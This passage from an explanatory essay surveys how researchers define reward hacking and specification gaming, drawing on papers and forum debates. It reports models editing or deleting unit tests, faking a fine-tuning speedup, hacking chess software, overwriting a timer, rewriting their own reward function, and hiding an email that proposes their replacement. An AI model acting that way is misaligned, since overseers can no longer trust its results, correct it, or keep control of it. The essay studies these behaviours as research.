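|---|---|---|
| Clean the bedroom and the kitchen | 0 | 2 |
| Clean only the attic | 1 | 1 |

Switching from the first policy to the second raises the proxy return from 0 to 1 and lowers the true return from 2 to 1, so the proxy is hackable. A proxy that rewarded both the attic and the bedroom would be unhackable, as long as the robot had to pick a fixed set of rooms. This proxy would give no reward for the kitchen, but it would never give a higher return to a set of rooms that the owner liked less.

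The proxy becomes hackable once the robot can act at random. Suppose it always cleans the kitchen, and cleans the attic half the time. Its expected proxy return is 0.5 and its expected true return is 1.5. If it cleaned only the attic, both would be 1, so switching would raise the proxy return and lower the true return. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, when every randomised policy is available, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two reward functions is constant. They admit that their test is conservative, because a proxy fails it if any harmful switch exists, however unlikely training is to find it.

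The definition fits the circling boat, with points as the proxy and racing as the true objective. It also fits the coding agent that reversed a unit test, if the proxy is passing tests and the true objective is working code. The two inequalities don't require the agent to have been trained on the proxy. Skalse and colleagues present reward hacking as a term from reinforcement learning, but their opening examples include universities that reject their best applicants to look more selective. They treat reward tampering as a special case, and call the line between tampering and gaming "somewhat imprecise", since a reward function could in principle penalise tampering too.

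Others have since tried to improve on this. Laidlaw opens the talk *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* with the boat, suggests that people can recognize reward hacking but struggle to define it, and proposes another formal definition.

### How recent papers relate the names

Some recent work treats the two names as one subject. Dharna and colleagues call them synonyms. *The Troy Moment* (2026), a study of what agents do when a task turns out to be impossible, defines both as optimizing the measured objective in a way that violates the intended one. Bista (2026) pairs them in one section of the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) uses "specification gaming" throughout its definition but borrows the distinction between proxy and true reward from Skalse and colleagues.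 Its environment includes a deliberate gap between the two rewards so that the study can measure exactly how much a remedy reduces it.

The word "cheating" can also refer to a narrower category within specification gaming. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) uses it this way for models that cheat on Cybench, a benchmark of offensive cybersecurity tasks, though it discusses them under a heading with both names.

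Two papers introduce new terms. *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026) defines specification gaming and reward hacking as separate but related concepts. It also proposes "semantic reward collapse" for what happens when training combines different kinds of dissatisfaction into one signal, so that the signal no longer shows why an answer lost points. A false claim and a rude tone might lower the score equally. The paper argues that this would need a different remedy from specification gaming, which developers usually address by refining the objective, but it hasn't yet confirmed the effect by experiment. The idea is close to "objective compression" in Wang and colleagues' survey of reward hacking, so readers may soon have to work out how the two terms relate.

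The other new term, "model exploitation", is easier to relate to the older one. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) copies the form of Skalse and colleagues' definition but replaces the two reward functions with two transition models, which predict what will happen after each action. Model exploitation is possible when one policy beats another under the first model but loses to it under the second. The paper prints the two definitions one after the other, so readers who know the older term can see what changed.

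### A sample of ten

The table covers these seven works and three others that also discuss the names. These ten are all the works that three full-text searches of arXiv returned for 2025 and 2026. The searches were for definitions of the names, for distinctions between them, and for "task gaming". "Amodei" stands for *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, "Krakovna" for DeepMind's 2020 post on specification gaming, and "Skalse" for the formal definition.

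| Paper | Main name | Stated relation between the names | Amodei | Krakovna | Skalse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* | Reward hacking | Synonyms, but also type and subtype | – | – | Yes |
| *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* | Both | Related, with separate definitions | Yes | Yes | – |
| *Reward Hacking Benchmark* | Reward hacking | Closely related, with different emphasis | – | Yes | – |
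| *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* | Reward hacking | None; it defines only reward hacking | – | – | Yes |
| Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues | Specification gaming | Synonyms in one sense, distinct in another | – | Yes | – |
| *Every Model Cheats* | Cheating | Paired in a heading | – | Probably | – |
| Dharna and colleagues | Reward hacking | Synonyms | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *The Troy Moment* | Both | One definition for both | – | Yes | – |
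| *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* | Specification gaming | Paired, with no explicit relation | – | Yes | Yes |
| Bista | Both | Paired in one section | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The citation columns cover only the passages that introduce or discuss the terms, so a paper with a dash may still have a citation elsewhere. "Probably" marks a paper that repeats DeepMind's definition almost word for word and gives a numbered reference.

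Seven of the ten works cite the DeepMind post, five cite Skalse and colleagues, and three cite *Concrete Problems*. The first figure is slightly inflated because Krakovna co-wrote one of the seven. The searches also favoured papers that mention both names, which are the most likely to cite work under both. They would seldom find researchers who know only the name "reward hacking". The sample therefore can't show how common each name is or how many people know only one. It also can't show a trend, since nine of the ten works date from 2026, or whether a particular list or survey deserves credit for the citations.

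### The dispute over cheating after training

Unlike the boat, a language model that cheats on a user's task after training earns no reward for it.

Users reported that o3, an OpenAI model, lied and cheated. In *steve2152's Shortform*, a thread of short forum posts that began in 2019, Steven Byrnes objected to calling this reward hacking. He defined reward hacking as getting a high reward in reinforcement learning through strategies that the reward's designers didn't want. By that definition, o3 might have reward-hacked during training, but nobody outside OpenAI knew whether it had. Alternatively, the training might have been impossible to cheat but made the model so ruthless in pursuing success that it cheated later.

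Another commenter pointed out that Anthropic had traced some of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's cheating on tests to reward hacking in training. Byrnes became more sympathetic to the idea that o3 cheated for a similar reason, but still thought a customer would be wrong to say that o3 had "reward-hacked by editing the unit tests".

Rauno Arike suggested keeping both terms but using "reward hacking" only for reinforcement learning. "Specification gaming" would cover any objective that a system satisfied literally but not as intended, including one in a prompt. Byrnes replied with a hypothetical customer who writes "Please debug this code. Don't cheat." If o3 then deletes the tests, Byrnes argued, it has violated its specification, not gamed it. Arike agreed that deleting tests after a plain request to debug code was just a failure to follow instructions, but said it would be specification gaming if the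 prompt had asked the model to get all the tests to pass. Arike thought a prompt that asked for passing tests and also forbade cheating was a corner case.

The coding agent from *ImpossibleBench*, which edited a test against its instructions, is very close to that corner case. The agent broke the specification if that means the prompt, but fully satisfied it if that means the evaluators' score, which counted passing tests.

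Kei (apparently Kei Nishimura-Gasparian) defended the wider use. People commonly apply both terms to unwanted behaviour that scores well on an evaluation, and Kei thought it useful to have a name that didn't depend on whether training was involved. Suppose Kei builds a test environment for a friend, and a model scores highly there by doing something Kei didn't want. It would be odd if Kei couldn't name the behaviour without first asking whether the friend had used the score for training.

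This is a good argument for people who evaluate commercial models, since they rarely know what happened in training, but it is weaker support for the phrase "reward hacking", which suggests a cause that the evaluator hasn't established. Byrnes complained that the phrase suggests the model would not cheat if training had offered no opportunities for successful cheating, and said people should state that hypothesis openly. Kei conceded that "specification gaming", taken literally, fits the wide meaning better than "reward hacking" does, and that Arike's division might be best.

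Both sides cited Krakovna's list of examples. Kei thought that the definition in its 2018 announcement fitted the wide use. Byrnes answered that the examples fitted the narrow one, because the boat did collect a high reward, and even in the evolutionary cases an objective scored the result highly. Kei then pointed to a newer entry in the spreadsheet, about a model that cheated in an evaluation by METR. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* describes the case, in which OpenAI's o1-preview had to make a fine-tuning program run faster without changing what the program did. After several failed attempts, o1-preview made the program copy the original model and add random noise to simulate fine-tuning.

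Kei admitted that the entry wasn't conclusive, since a term's use can change. The list shows that its maintainers accept cheating in evaluations as specification gaming, but a reader who thinks the term should be narrower can say that the newer entries don't belong. Krakovna's rule about hacks and surprises doesn't help settle this, because it doesn't cover training.

### Each kind without the other

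*Confusion around the term reward hacking* replaces the disputed term "reward hacking" with two more precise ones. "Misspecified-reward exploitation" means that training reinforced high-scoring behaviour that developers would have preferred not to reward. "Task gaming" means cheating on a task specified in the prompt. A model can do both, as when training rewards it for cheating on coding tests and it then cheats on a user's tests.

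Misspecified-reward exploitation can occur without task gaming, in which a model cheats on a task in its prompt. If raters prefer flattery more than developers realise, a model trained on their ratings becomes sycophantic. Training with a monitor that penalises suspicious reasoning may lead a model to disguise its reasoning. A more trivial example is a reward model that gives higher scores to answers containing the word "genuinely", which would lead the trained model to overuse it.

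Task gaming can also appear without a misspecified reward. Researchers have produced it by training a model on documents about reward hacking and, in another experiment, by training with perfectly accurate outcome labels. The post adds two speculative causes. Sound training might make a model so persistent that it cheats when honest methods fail. Training a model to have an eager personality might have the same effect, even if none of the training conversations offered a chance to cheat. *The Troy Moment* also treats persistence as a precursor of cheating, because an agent that keeps trying after it has exhausted legitimate methods may start looking for a loophole.

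The distinction matters for choosing a remedy. Developers who find task gaming may spend months closing loopholes in their training environments, but this will help less than they hope if the behaviour comes from persistence or from something the model read. The post suggests also making models more willing to admit defeat. It recommends keeping "reward hacking" for the exploitation of misspecified rewards, on the grounds that this fits existing definitions better.

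METR explains in a footnote that the models receive no reward for their scores on its evaluations, and takes their cheating there as evidence that they learned during training to cheat for more reward. In a comment on *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, the post's author welcomed the clarification but replied that METR's results don't fully establish this, since persistence learned from well-specified training could also explain them.

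Even with the two new terms, people classify some cases differently. Byrnes argued that sycophancy isn't reward hacking unless the average user dislikes it, and guessed that the average user likes quite a lot of it. Under the post's definitions, sycophancy is misspecified-reward exploitation if the developers didn't want it. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues list it as a form of specification gaming in deployment. Part of this disagreement is about whose wishes count, which is also the main ambiguity in the word "alignment".

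### A prediction that almost fell to a word

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, nearly conceded an error because of the shared name. In 2022 Turner had argued that reinforcement learning would not produce systems that mainly pursue their reward signal for its own sake. When reports of reward hacking multiplied, people asked whether those reports refuted the argument, and Turner drafted a post admitting the prediction was partly wrong.

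Turner then remembered what the prediction was about. He explains in *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target* that nearly all the reported cases were models finding unintended solutions to tasks, such as writing the expected test answers directly into their code. This doesn't show that reward is a model's goal. One experiment did test for interference with the reward. Researchers tried to lead Claude step by step towards rewriting its own reward function, and it did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. Turner thinks the confusion would not have arisen if everyone had said "specification gaming".

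One commenter doubted that the line between gaming and tampering was so clear. In their example, a model that had to make a function run faster instead overwrote the timer so that it read zero, which could be seen as either an unintended solution or an attack on the reward. Another commenter preferred to treat the timer as an input to the reward function, much like a camera, but agreed that there would be edge cases. Changing the name would therefore have spared Turner a false alarm, but the old difficulty of separating gaming from tampering would have remained.

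### Studying deployment separately

In May 2026 Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues adopted a version of Arike's division, keeping "reward hacking" mostly for training. They acknowledge in a footnote that the term also has a wider sense. If Kei from the forum is the same person, this is a rare case where an argument about names can be traced from a forum to a research paper. The older usage remains in the name of the code repository, "reward-hacking-evals".

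Because they studied deployment by itself, the researchers could include tasks with no known matching training reward. Five of their eight settings involve no coding. In one, a model answers customers' questions and must send each customer a link for rating its work. It counts as gaming if the model leaves out the link more often for angry customers than for friendly ones. In another, a model sorts a user's emails, one of which recommends replacing the model with a better assistant. The researchers checked whether the model hid that email more often than a similar one about replacing a different product.

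They also tested whether training affects the behaviour, using four pairs of openly available models. In each pair, the second model had received additional reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning, and it gamed specifications 32 to 170 percent more often than the first. Averaged across models, the increase was 301 percent in coding settings and 43 percent in the others.

This is good evidence that reasoning training makes gaming more common, but it doesn't settle the argument between METR and its critic. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues say that the models may have gamed similar tasks in training, or generalised to gaming from training runs without any. Only the first would be reward hacking in the narrow sense. To tell the two apart, someone would have to inspect the training runs or repeat the training in environments with no loopholes.

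### One chess experiment, three labels

An experiment by Palisade Research shows how the wide and narrow meanings can affect a review of evidence. Palisade told language models to win against a strong chess program. Some reasoning models attacked the game's software instead of playing better chess, and *Every Model Cheats* reports that o3 did so in 88 percent of runs. Palisade called this specification gaming, and Arike notes that its paper explicitly avoids claiming to have shown reward hacking. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* calls the behaviour task gaming, because the researchers neither trained the models nor analysed their training.

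The October review by Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, assesses 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI system escape human control. It defines reward hacking as a reinforcement learning agent "exploiting a misspecified reward", and uses two studies as evidence for it, the chess experiment and the experiment by Denison and colleagues that Turner discussed. Denison and colleagues trained models in a series of environments that were increasingly easy to game, then checked whether the models would rewrite their own reward function.

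Uuk and colleagues acknowledge that the two studies deal with "related but distinct phenomena", but treat them as independent studies that converge on weak evidence for reward hacking. They also rate each study on construct validity, which is whether it measures the property it is supposed to measure. The chess study, which includes no training, gets the top score of "reasonable", while the study that trained models on exploitable rewards gets only "proceed with caution". This is the reverse of what the review's own definition would lead one to expect.

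Reward hacking would keep its "weakly plausible" rating if the chess study were moved elsewhere, because the review's rules require only one study with weak but uncontested positive evidence. But the review could no longer claim that the two studies converge. A regulator who read only the summary would think that two teams had found the same thing, when one had found models cheating at a game and the other had found that training on small exploits occasionally led to tampering.

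### Shared citations, different meanings

The seven papers in the sample that cite DeepMind's post differ on how the names relate. Two equate them, two call them related but different, two discuss them together without stating a relation, and Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues use both a wide and a narrow sense. A reader who starts from any of the seven can follow the citation to the post and its examples, but can't learn from it what the citing paper means by its terms. A count of shared citations would therefore make this literature look better connected than it is.

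The post is easy for different literatures to cite, partly because it is ambiguous. Its definition mentions only an "objective", which could be a training reward or a request in a prompt, but most of its discussion concerns reinforcement learning. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* therefore lists it among works that assume the narrow meaning, while Kei cites it in support of the wide one. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* cites it for specification gaming and, in the next sentence, for reward hacking, a phrase the post never uses.

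Skalse and colleagues' definition is harder to misread, and the papers on the cleaning gridworld and on faulty world models both use its mathematics. But people who share the formula can still choose what counts as the proxy. Byrnes requires it to be the reward used in training, whereas Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues accept any evaluation function. Rogero goes further and counts as reward hacking the case of a model trained without reinforcement learning to detect pneumonia from labelled chest scans. The model had learned to recognise scans from hospitals where pneumonia was more common, and it did much worse on unfamiliar scans. Krakovna's list no longer seems to include the very similar case of the rulers in photographs of skin lesions.
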